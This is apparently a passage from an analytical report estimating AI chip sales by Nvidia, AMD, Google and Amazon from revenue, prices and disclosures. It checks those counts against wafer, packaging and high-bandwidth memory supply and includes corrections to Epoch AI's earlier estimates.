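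The July to September estimate combines parts of two fiscal quarters. The earlier quarter ended on 26 July and brought in $89.0 billion, equivalent to 1.57 million GB300s under the same assumptions. Twenty-six of its 91 days fell in July, so it contributes about 450,000. The later quarter contributes 66 of its 91 days, or 1.30 million, which brings the total for July to September to about 1.75 million.

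Nvidia's next fiscal quarter has an extra week, which complicates converting its revenue to calendar years. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a reprint of the company's release, includes a forecast of $130 billion in total revenue for that quarter. That would be a 12% increase in total, but only 4% per week. Of the quarter's 98 days, 67 fall in 2026, so a modeller who assumed the usual 91 days would overstate the quarter's contribution to 2026 revenue by 8%.

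### Checking the model against Nvidia's count

The only broad check on these estimates comes from shipment figures that Jensen Huang gave in late 2025. His figures, which exclude China, amount to 4 million Hopper GPUs and, through October, 3 million Blackwells, once his count of Blackwell dies is converted to chips. Epoch AI compared its model with these figures.

| | Huang | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
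|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The error in the total chip count is small partly by luck, because overcounting Hoppers offsets undercounting Blackwells. The errors offset each other less when measured in H100e, because each Blackwell counts for more than a Hopper.

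The Hopper figure is also a weaker test of the model than it appears, because Epoch AI raised the Hopper prices it assumed for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure. Higher prices lower the estimated chip count, so without that adjustment the model would have overshot 4 million by more.

Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 per chip for his count of 4 million. Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's computing revenue by Hopper's estimated share each quarter and gets a total of about $126 billion. At $25,000 per chip, that would be 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000, it would be 4.2 million, which fits Huang's count, but most sources reported prices well below $30,000 for 2024 and 2025.

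Rounding could explain some of this. If Huang rounded to the nearest million chips, the true number was between 3.5 and 4.5 million. Revenue of $126 billion then implies $28,000–36,000 per chip, and revenue of $100 billion implies $22,000–29,000. But for any given number of chips, $126 billion implies a price 26% higher than $100 billion does, so for rounding to explain the whole difference, Huang would also have had to round $126 billion down to $100 billion.

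More likely, some of the $126 billion didn't come from Hopper chips. The 6% estimate for server parts would remove about $7 billion, and a 3% allowance for software and cloud nearly $4 billion. Epoch AI's model also counts sales of the cheaper L40 as Hopper revenue, and one analyst forecast those sales at $2–3 billion for 2023. These deductions leave about $112 billion, or $28,000 for each of 4 million chips. A speaker could reasonably round that to $100 billion, though each deduction is uncertain.

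Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain 5.08 million dies and Huang said 6 million. Epoch AI may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Reassigning the roughly $9 billion attributed to the 300,000 surplus Hoppers to Blackwell would add about 220,000 Blackwells and bring the die count to 5.5 million, which just rounds to 6 million. However, Epoch AI regards Nvidia's remarks on the 2025 split as fairly specific, which makes such an error less likely.

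Lower prices could also close the gap. Multiplying Epoch AI's Blackwell counts by its middle prices gives revenue of about $100 billion. Dividing that by 3 million chips gives $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of the GB200 range and well below the GB300 range. Epoch AI prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but standalone B200s and B300s cost slightly less, and B100s cost even less. These variants are also less powerful, so if they made up the missing chips, the shortfall in computing power would be smaller than 15%.

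Epoch AI chose not to resolve the difference, and its later figures appear to include it. Its estimate of 3.4 million Blackwells by the end of 2025 is about what the original model gives after two more months of sales. If the same error applied to the quarter to October 2026, the 1.54 million Blackwells in the worked example would become 1.82 million. Higher memory costs may have raised prices since then, which would lower the estimate, and Nvidia's November results did not include a new unit count to check it against.

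### AMD and Monte Carlo simulation

AMD's Instinct chips compete with Nvidia's, but their sales are harder to estimate because AMD reports their revenue in the same data centre segment as its EPYC server CPUs. The segment's revenue was $12.6 billion in 2024. The main evidence for the AI chips' share that year is AMD's statement that they brought in more than $5 billion, about 40% of the segment. Without such a statement, a modeller who could only place the share between 35% and 45% would estimate AI chip revenue at $4.4–5.7 billion, and uncertainty about the price per chip would add to the uncertainty in the number sold.

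Monte Carlo simulation combines several uncertain inputs into one range. The modeller gives each input a range of plausible values. A computer then draws one value for each input at random, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times.

For AMD in 2024, suppose that AI revenue was between $5.0 and $5.5 billion, since AMD would probably have announced a higher threshold if it had passed one. Suppose also that 90–100% of it came from the chips themselves, and that the average price had a 90% chance of being between $10,000 and $20,000. These ranges are for illustration and are not Epoch AI's. Three draws might look like this:

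| Draw | AI revenue | Share from chips | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.1B | 97% | $12,000 | 412,000 |
| 2 | $5.4B | 92% | $17,500 | 284,000 |
| 3 | $5.2B | 95% | $14,000 | 353,000 |

After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the answers from lowest to highest. The middle one is about 350,000 chips. Discarding the lowest 500 and the highest 500 leaves a 90% interval of roughly 250,000 to 500,000.

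Combining the ends of the ranges would give 225,000 to 550,000. The simulated interval is narrower because high revenue, a high chip share and a low price rarely occur in the same draw. Nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty about the price. If the modeller knew the price exactly, the interval would shrink to about 7% either side of the middle, so finding a reliable AMD invoice would help far more than a more precise revenue figure.

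The result also depends on which errors the modeller treats as related. Suppose the simulation covers four equal quarters and draws a new price for each. High and low prices then partly cancel, and the interval for the year narrows from a factor of about 1.4 either way to about 1.2. This narrowing is correct only if the pricing errors are independent. If all four prices come from one analyst whose estimates are 20% too high, every quarter is wrong in the same direction, so the simulation should use a single price draw for the whole year. Product shares are also related because they must add up to 100%, so a draw that gives more revenue to one chip must take it from another.

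More draws cannot correct a price range that is in the wrong place. If AMD's true average price had been $25,000, it would have sold about 200,000 chips, and the simulation would still have produced the wrong interval after a million draws. But an error of this size has little effect on the world total. AMD's $5 billion was about 5% of the $102.3 billion that Nvidia earned from computing products in its nearest financial year, and a 15% error in Nvidia's count would involve more chips than AMD sold.

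## Estimating Google and Amazon chips from supplier revenue, costs and disclosures

Google doesn't sell the TPUs it installs in its own data centres, and their cost is included in its capex together with buildings, power equipment and Nvidia chips. Amazon uses its Trainium chips itself or rents them out, and the rent is part of its cloud revenue. Neither company reports chip revenue or chip prices, so their output can't be estimated by dividing revenue by price, as it can for Nvidia.

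For Google, estimators can use its payments to Broadcom in place of sales revenue, and production costs to estimate a rough price. Amazon does more of the work itself and pays its design partners much less, so their accounts are less useful. Estimators have relied instead on evidence about Amazon's data centres and, since February 2026, on a chip count from Amazon.

### What Google pays Broadcom

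Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter, but that figure includes networking chips. Its executives have said that custom accelerators, which the company calls XPUs, make up about 65–70% of it. The calculation is:

number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom-chip share × Google's share ÷ average price of a TPU

In fiscal 2024 Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI revenue, which implies $8–8.5 billion for custom chips. Its main custom-chip customers were Google and Meta. Meta reported paying Broadcom about $987 million that year, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that sum leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google, or a little more if some of Meta's payments were for other products.

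In fiscal 2025 Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion. Custom chips, at 65% of that, brought in $13 billion, and Epoch AI assigns about $12 billion of this to Google. As a check, it assumes that Google's payments to Broadcom grew roughly 75%, as fast as its total capital spending, which gives $12–13 billion. This is weak support, since the top of that range would leave no custom-chip revenue from Broadcom's other customers. Other analysts' estimates run from $11 billion to $13 billion.

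### From production cost to price

Epoch AI adds up four costs for each version of the TPU: the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and other parts such as power delivery hardware and the circuit board. The cost of a die depends on the yield. For example, if a hypothetical $20,000 wafer held 60 dies and 70% of them worked, each of the 42 good dies would cost about $480. Memory costs roughly $10–20 per gigabyte.

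Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, turns cost into price:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make. At a margin of 60% it would sell for $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median price estimate of about $12,000. The margin adds more uncertainty to the price than the cost does. Moving from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's cost range ($4,600 to $5,500) raises the price by 20%, while doing the same for its margin range (50% to 65%) raises it by 43%.

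The evidence on the margin comes mostly from remarks to investors. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said they earned less than that, and UBS estimated 55%. When someone suggested 45–50% on an earnings call in early 2026, Tan firmly rejected that range, and Epoch AI takes his answer to mean 60–65%. A chief executive has reasons to talk margins up, but Tan's remarks and the UBS estimate are both compatible with a margin near 60%.

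Outside price estimates agree well for the older TPUs but differ for the v7. One research firm estimates $8,000 per chip, another analyst estimates $13,000, and the news site The Information reported $12,000. The same spending would buy 50% more chips at $8,000 than at $12,000.

### Dividing by the right mix

TPU versions differ so much in price that the average price depends on which ones Broadcom was making. This table combines Epoch AI's costs and prices with its January 2026 estimates of how many chips shipped between 1 January and 2 November 2025, the end of Broadcom's fiscal year.

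| Version | Production cost | Median price | H100e per chip | Chips | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 96,000 | 19,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 128,000 | 59,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 2,050,000 | 1,902,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 80,000 | 187,000 |
| All | | $4,400 (average) | 0.92 | 2,354,000 | 2,168,000 |

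Dividing the fiscal year's $12 billion by the average price of $4,400 gives about 2.7 million TPUs. Using the v7's price because it was the newest chip would have given one million.

The mix affects computing power even more. A million dollars buys about 74 H100e of v5e chips or 226 H100e of v6e chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its model, mainly by assuming that production had switched to newer versions faster. The revision raised the estimates of TPU numbers by 5%, spending by 3% and computing power by 36%.

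Google publishes very little about the mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with people who know the industry. These experts said that Broadcom's production lines switch quickly from one TPU to its successor, whereas Nvidia makes two generations at the same time for several quarters. Low-cost inference chips (v5e, then v6e) and larger training chips (v5p, then v7) follow separate sequences. Readers can't check what the experts said. The resulting estimates have wide intervals when a chip is new. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated 51,000 v7s, with a 90% interval from 24,000 to 78,000.

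### The third quarter of 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 provided 2 million H100e. That is an average of 2.5 each, slightly more than a v7 provides. The difference could be due to rounding or to the next version, the v8i, since CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun production shipments of it. The previous quarter's average was about 2.1, which suggests that Broadcom was still shipping some v6es.

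At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion. Broadcom had $16.7 billion of AI revenue in its fiscal third quarter, which ended in early August, and forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). If revenue was spread evenly within each quarter, Broadcom's AI revenue for July to September would be about $20 billion. If custom chips were still 65% of that, they brought in $13 billion, and TPUs accounted for 73% of custom chip revenue. Using only the fiscal third quarter, the TPU share would be 88%. HSBC forecast 78% for 2026, so the estimate is at least consistent with Broadcom's accounts.

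The estimate fits less well with another forecast. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* expected TPU shipments to grow by more than 40% in 2026, but Epoch AI's January data show about 781,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2025, almost as many as the estimate for a year later. Spending rose 2.7-fold over that year, but the average price rose almost as much. The disputed v7 price could explain the disagreement, because at $8,000 each the same $9.6 billion would buy 1.2 million chips, 54% more than the year before. Purchases from a second supplier could also explain it. TrendForce cites reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, has reserved wafers for TPUs, and Broadcom's revenue excludes any chips that Google buys through MediaTek.

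### When outsiders buy TPUs

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 Tan named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for TPUs. SemiAnalysis put the order at about 400,000 v7 chips, according to LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*. That comes to $25,000 per chip, twice what Google pays, probably because Anthropic is buying complete racks with networking and other parts.

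Dividing all TPU revenue by $12,000 would give an estimate of 833,000 chips for this order. If such sales had made up $2.5 billion of the $9.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the true count would have been about 690,000 chips, rather than the 800,000 this method gives. Modellers therefore need to split TPU revenue by customer, but Broadcom doesn't publish that split.

Direct sales also change who owns the chips. Epoch AI initially attributed every TPU to Google in its ownership estimates and planned to revisit this once Broadcom began selling to others. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom was shipping TPU v7s for Anthropic by the summer of 2026, along with custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

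Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue was easy to isolate in 2024, because Broadcom had only one other big custom-chip customer and that customer disclosed its spending. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* now lists six. With $13 billion of custom-chip revenue in a quarter, an error of five percentage points in Google's share would change the estimate by about 54,000 TPUs.

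### How Epoch AI overcounted Trainium2

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon would have 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. On 5 February 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and even the bottom of its plausible range, 2 million, was well above that figure. Epoch AI corrected the estimate in March.

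The Trainium2 estimate started from two Amazon campuses built for Anthropic, at New Carlisle in Indiana and Canton in Mississippi. From satellite images and company statements, You and colleagues expected the campuses to hold 1.3 million Trainium2s by early January 2026, one million of them at New Carlisle. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gives a total of 2.6 million, and they rounded it to 2.5 million.

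Both numbers were uncertain. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips at New Carlisle by October 2025 and planned to have a million by the end of the year. You et al. noted that nobody had confirmed that Amazon reached a million, but argued that it had very likely at least bought that many chips. Epoch AI later lowered its estimate for New Carlisle to 714,000 in late December and put Canton at 320,000, for a total of 1.03 million.

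The 50% share was a judgement based on mixed evidence. The share had to be well below 100%, because Anthropic had used some Trainium chips before the campuses opened and Amazon needed some for its own services. Other evidence suggested a share above 50%. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as the campuses came online. If all of that growth came from the campuses, they accounted for at least 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%, of the rented chips. SemiAnalysis also described Anthropic as the only large outside user, with needs well above Amazon's own.

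Epoch AI's later model, which it published alongside the correction, divides the share into two parts. The campuses held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. Multiplying the middle values gives 58%. Different combinations produce very different totals:

| Chips at the two sites | Sites' share of all Trainium2s | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 million (original) | 50% (original) | 2.6 million |
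| 1.03 million (revised) | 50% | 2.1 million |
| 1.03 million | 58% (revised) | 1.8 million |
| 1.30 million | 93% | 1.4 million |
| 1.03 million | 74% | 1.4 million |
| 0.82 million | 58% | 1.4 million |

If the original site count was right, 93% of all Trainium2s were at these two campuses, which is hard to believe. With the revised site count, the share would have to be 74%, close to the highest value that Epoch AI's ranges allow. In the last row, New Carlisle has only 500,000 chips, and the total comes out right without raising the share.

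Amazon's February announcement still described the Anthropic project as having "500,000+" chips, though that figure may have been out of date. Epoch AI's own timeline also suggests that its site count was too high. The timeline has Amazon receiving 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, which adds up to the 750,000 that Epoch AI estimates the two campuses held by the middle of 2025. Both estimates can be right only if Amazon had put every Trainium2 it owned into those campuses. Otherwise, either the campuses held fewer chips or Amazon received more of its chips early.

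A better estimate was available at the time. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2s would be produced that year. SemiAnalysis' figures implied that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, so about 275,000 were made in 2024 and the total for both years was almost 1.4 million. You et al. knew of the forecast but thought it too low because the two campuses alone seemed to hold 1.3 million chips, even though that count was their least certain input and the forecast was an independent check on it.

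The correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100e. It nearly halved the count of Trainium2s, but the removed chips made up only about 4% of the world's stock of computing power.

### What "landed" means

Amazon's number is also ambiguous. Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* quotes the chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call. His word "landed" could mean that the chips were running or only that they had arrived, though MarketBeat took it to mean that Amazon had deployed them. The number also seems to be for 5 February, not the end of December.

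In Epoch AI's timeline, about 650,000 Trainium2s arrived in the second half of 2025, or 3,500 a day. If "landed" means delivered, some 130,000 of the 1.4 million arrived after the year ended, leaving 1.27 million at the end of December. If it means running, and installation takes three months, all 1.4 million had arrived by early November and another 200,000 would have followed by the end of the year, for a total of 1.6 million. Both totals are far below 2.5 million. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way, a range that includes the lower total but falls slightly short of the higher one.

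The number of older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips Amazon has is even less certain. SemiAnalysis' production chart implies about 200,000 in 2024. The research firm Omdia counted 1.3 million Amazon AI chips of all types that year, which would leave about a million older ones. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even a million would provide less than a fifth of the total computing power of Amazon's own chips.

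### Trainium3

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, though Jassy wrote in a letter that shipping began at the start of 2026. Amazon has not said how many Trainium3 chips it has made. Morgan Stanley's forecast included about 180,000 for 2025, but TSMC packages chips well before Amazon receives them, and the forecast was a year old when Trainium3 went into use. Epoch AI left the chip out of the model it published in early 2026, accepting that its Amazon total might be too low.

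Amazon's revenue figures don't help much in estimating its AI chip output. In July 2026 Amazon reported that its chips business had passed $25 billion a year in revenue, but that figure includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor. Rental income also depends on how many hours customers use a chip, and the same chip brings in revenue year after year.

Most recently, Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 570,000 chips a quarter, compared with roughly 325,000 Trainium2s a quarter in late 2025. But Jassy did not separate Amazon's own chips from the Nvidia chips it buys. The 570,000 chips would add anywhere from under 0.4 million H100e, if all were Trainium2s, to 1.4 million, if all were GB300s. The figure therefore gives only an upper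 limit on Trainium3 installations.

Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the same call. If Amazon sells the chips outright, the sales revenue could provide better evidence, because dividing it by a price would give an estimate of the number sold.

### Chips that nobody has added

Epoch AI's total omits the in-house chips of Microsoft and Meta, Intel's Gaudi, and the products of smaller designers such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. It believes these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on fairly shallow research into each company, the amounts of memory and packaging that other designers use, and the argument that it would have heard about any chip selling on the scale of AMD's.

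The few public numbers support this for the end of 2025. The count includes about 20 million H100e, so the missing chips would have had to add 2.2 million to make up 10% of the total. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but it probably fell short, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory that year. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Even 500,000 of them at a fifth of an H100 each would add only 100,000 H100e. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, less than 1% of Nvidia's. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chip, but The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* judged in December 2025 that only Google and Amazon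 had widely deployed their own training chips.

The 10% limit seems less likely to hold for new sales in late 2026. If 65% of Broadcom's forecast $21.7 billion in quarterly revenue comes from custom chips and 22% of that from customers other than Google, as HSBC's forecast implies, those customers are spending about $3.1 billion a quarter. At the TPU v7's price and speed, that would buy 0.6 million H100e, compared with 2 million from TPUs and 3.9 million from Nvidia's Blackwells in their latest quarters. Some of the money may be for Anthropic's TPUs, which the count should already include. The rest pays for chips such as OpenAI's, which had only just begun to ship and are outside Epoch AI's list of designers.

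## Checking chip counts against wafers, packaging and memory

A chip count based on revenue has a physical ceiling. Every accelerator needs silicon, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so a count that requires more of any of these than the factories could supply is too high. Epoch AI's component database applies this check to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The conversions, following Epoch AI's *Methodology*, are:

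logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because TSMC can't recover the dies and memory from a package that fails.

### A year of Blackwells

A teardown in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found that the B200 has two dies, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, and eight stacks of memory beside them. Epoch AI puts each die at about 800 square millimetres. About 62 dies fit on a 300 mm wafer, fewer than the 85 its area would allow, because rectangular dies leave unused space at the round edge. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 60% yield, 37 of the 62 work, enough for 18 GPUs with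 two dies each.

The dies cover 1,600 square millimetres, and the eight memory stacks, each 11 by 11 mm, cover another 968. Allowing for gaps, the package needs a base about 53 mm square, and about 16 of these fit on a CoWoS wafer. Suppose 90% of the packages work.

Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 3.2 million Blackwells in 2025, of which 1.7 million had 192 gigabytes of memory and 1.5 million had 288. At $15 per gigabyte, they needed:

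| Component | Needed | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (5 nm family) | 191,000 | 2.4 million | 8% |
| CoWoS wafers | 222,000 | 645,000 | 34% |
| HBM | $12.6B (843 million GB) | $35B | 36% |

The wafer, packaging and memory figures come from different sources. TSMC reports revenue by process generation, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated wafer price to get the number of wafers. For the last quarter of 2025, revenue of $10.08 billion and a price of $17,500 per wafer give 576,000 wafers, or 640,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. Analysts put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it totalled 645,000 wafers for the year. The memory figure is Micron's estimate of the market.

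### Components used before the sale

The table compares chips sold in 2025 with components made in 2025, but many of those components went into chips Nvidia sold in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about ten weeks before a chip is sold, and that packaging, which uses the memory, begins about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns two thirds of the packaging and memory for each quarter's chip sales to the previous quarter.

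Nvidia sold about 651,000 Blackwells in the second quarter of 2025 and 888,000 in the third. The packaging it used in the second quarter was enough for a third of that quarter's sales and two-thirds of the next quarter's, or 809,000 chips, 24% more than it sold in the second quarter. Its revenue suggests that it sold 1.3 million in the first quarter of 2026. If so, the components used during 2025 went into 3.7 million Blackwells, which would have taken 258,000 CoWoS wafers, or 40% of the supply.

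The lag is uncertain. For logic, Epoch AI uses 10 weeks in its methodology, 12 in its *FAQ* and 16 in an earlier analysis.

Some chips use components but never appear in revenue. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. It also wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, after the US restricted exports in April 2025. Epoch AI divides that sum by the H20's production cost and gets 600,000–700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. It includes both groups of chips when it estimates Nvidia's component use. Inventory can also cause double counting, because a half-finished chip in December's accounts may appear again in the next quarter's sales. Epoch AI leaves out AMD's half-finished chips because it already has AMD's sales for early 2026.

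### What each designer used in 2025

| Designer | CoWoS wafers | Share of HBM, Epoch AI | Share of HBM, TrendForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 81,000 | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 55,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | about 47,000 | 6% | 8% |
| All four | about 560,000 | 90% | 95% |

The four designers used about 87% of CoWoS supply but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers. Nvidia's memory purchases nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion, while the HBM market doubled.

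Epoch AI's headline figures are slightly different, at over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS and 12% of logic. These figures keep chips in their year of sale and move the supply window earlier instead, which gives a smaller supply because capacity was growing. Dividing the same 560,000 wafers by that smaller supply of 580,000–625,000 would give about 93% at the midpoint.

JP Morgan's estimate of 52,000 CoWoS wafers for AMD is close to Epoch AI's. Its estimate of 96,000 for Broadcom is well above Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, perhaps because Broadcom also makes chips for Meta. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how independent these figures are.

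The unexplained remainder can also be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of HBM, worth $2.65 billion, went to none of the four designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that December, just before US export controls took effect. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12–15 a gigabyte, those shipments would account for $1.3–1.7 billion of the remainder.

### Secret yields and secondhand capacity figures

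Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes die yields for Blackwell. An analysis on xpu.pub uses 45% for illustration, compared with Epoch AI's 60%. The lower figure would raise the logic requirement in the worked example from 191,000 wafers to 255,000, which is still only 11% of supply. Packaging yield matters more. Epoch AI's range for the B200 is 65% to 95%, and the 3.2 million Blackwells would need 308,000 CoWoS wafers at the low end and 211,000 at the high end, a difference of 15% of the year's supply. This uncertainty has probably shrunk since, judging by *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

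Capacity estimates vary as much as yields. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI's sources gave 90,000–110,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 to at least 120,000–130,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. TrendForce has since reported 120,000–140,000 for TSMC, plus 50,000–60,000 of new capacity at outside packaging firms. A modeller who leaves out those firms may wrongly reject an accurate chip count because it appears to exceed packaging capacity.

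Another reason logic wafers are a weak check on chip counts is that phones, PCs and networking chips use most of them. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. If the 2025 chip count were double the true number, AI chips' share of logic wafers would be 5% instead of 10%, and neither looks impossible. Memory is a much better check for an overcount, because doubling a correct count would push HBM use to 180% of supply.

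Measuring memory in dollars requires the modeller to have the right price. Epoch AI also has to infer quarterly HBM sales, for example by dividing the part of SK Hynix's memory revenue that comes from HBM by the company's estimated market share. It trusts its annual totals more than its figures for any single quarter.

### High use and binding limits

A component limits output if more of it would mean more finished chips. Suppose designers have enough logic for five million GPUs, packaging for four million and memory for 3.5 million. Memory limits them to 3.5 million GPUs, and extra packaging would go unused even though they already use 88% of the packaging they have.

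A high AI share of an input doesn't by itself show that the input is limiting chip output. CoWoS has few uses outside AI, so AI designers would take most of it even during a glut. Their share was 98–99% in late 2024 and early 2025, when packaging was scarce, and was still 83–86% for the rest of 2025, after the shortage eased. An average across all types of CoWoS can also hide a shortage of one type. In mid-2025 there were reports of spare capacity in the older CoWoS-S, while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needs remained in short supply.

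Buyers' behaviour is better evidence that memory was scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that big customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines. Few buyers would do that if they could get enough memory by placing an order. The four designers' share of HBM had also risen, from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Logic constrained chip output less, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for existing wafers instead of waiting for a new factory.

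### The shortage in late 2026

Epoch AI's component series stops at the end of 2025, so the evidence for 2026 comes from company statements and supply-chain reporting. It points to shortages of all three components.

In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). A year earlier, DIGITIMES, which published that report, had considered a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely. ad hoc news (2026) cites a TrendForce estimate that supply fell about 20% short of demand in June and that the gap could narrow to 10% by the end of the year. TSMC was considering a 20% price rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

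Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reports that 3 nm and 2 nm wafers were also scarce by September. AI chip designers are moving to 3 nm with chips such as Nvidia's Rubin, so they draw on a smaller supply of wafers. In 2025 they used roughly two logic wafers for every three CoWoS wafers. If all of TSMC's packaging, at 130,000 wafers a month, went to 3 nm chips in that ratio, those chips would need about 87,000 logic wafers a month. That is nearly half of the 180,000 3 nm wafers a month forecast in TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). The true share is lower because Blackwell still uses the older process, but outbidding phone makers gets harder as that share rises.

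Memory is probably still the tightest of the three, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. In April, Morgan Stanley named HBM and substrates, the boards underneath the packages, as the key constraints and ruled out electricity, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026). Public data don't allow a firm ranking, though, and the main constraint may differ by chip designer. For example, a company with memory under contract may be waiting for packaging.

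TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to start easing in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of a large packaging expansion, though the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC, however, expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It told investors in October that demand exceeded supply even after it had examined customers' finances, data centre construction and access to power, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Both forecasts could be right if packaging improves while wafers run short.

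### Dearer memory

Memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of that increase came from putting more memory on each chip. Component spending grew by $30 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that growth. In 2026, memory prices rose too.

Price rises can mislead anyone who measures memory supply in dollars. If HBM went from $15 to $22.50 per gigabyte, a modeller still using $15 would overstate the number of gigabytes by 50%, and might accept a chip count that the real supply couldn't support. The effect on a chip count based on revenue is smaller, because the same rise would add $2,160 to the cost of a GB300 processor, about 5% of its price.

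### When to overrule a revenue-based count

Comparing a chip count with component supply can show that the count is too high, but rarely that it is too low, because unlisted designers, idle capacity or stockpiles could account for any leftover supply. In Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the chance that the four designers' estimated use exceeded the world's supply was about 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM. The chip counts are therefore consistent with component supply, but the comparison can't settle smaller disagreements. Jensen Huang's figure for Blackwell shipments through October 2025 was about 460,000 chips above Epoch AI's. Those chips would have needed some 32,000 CoWoS wafers and $1.8 billion of memory, each about 5% of the year's supply, so either figure could be right.

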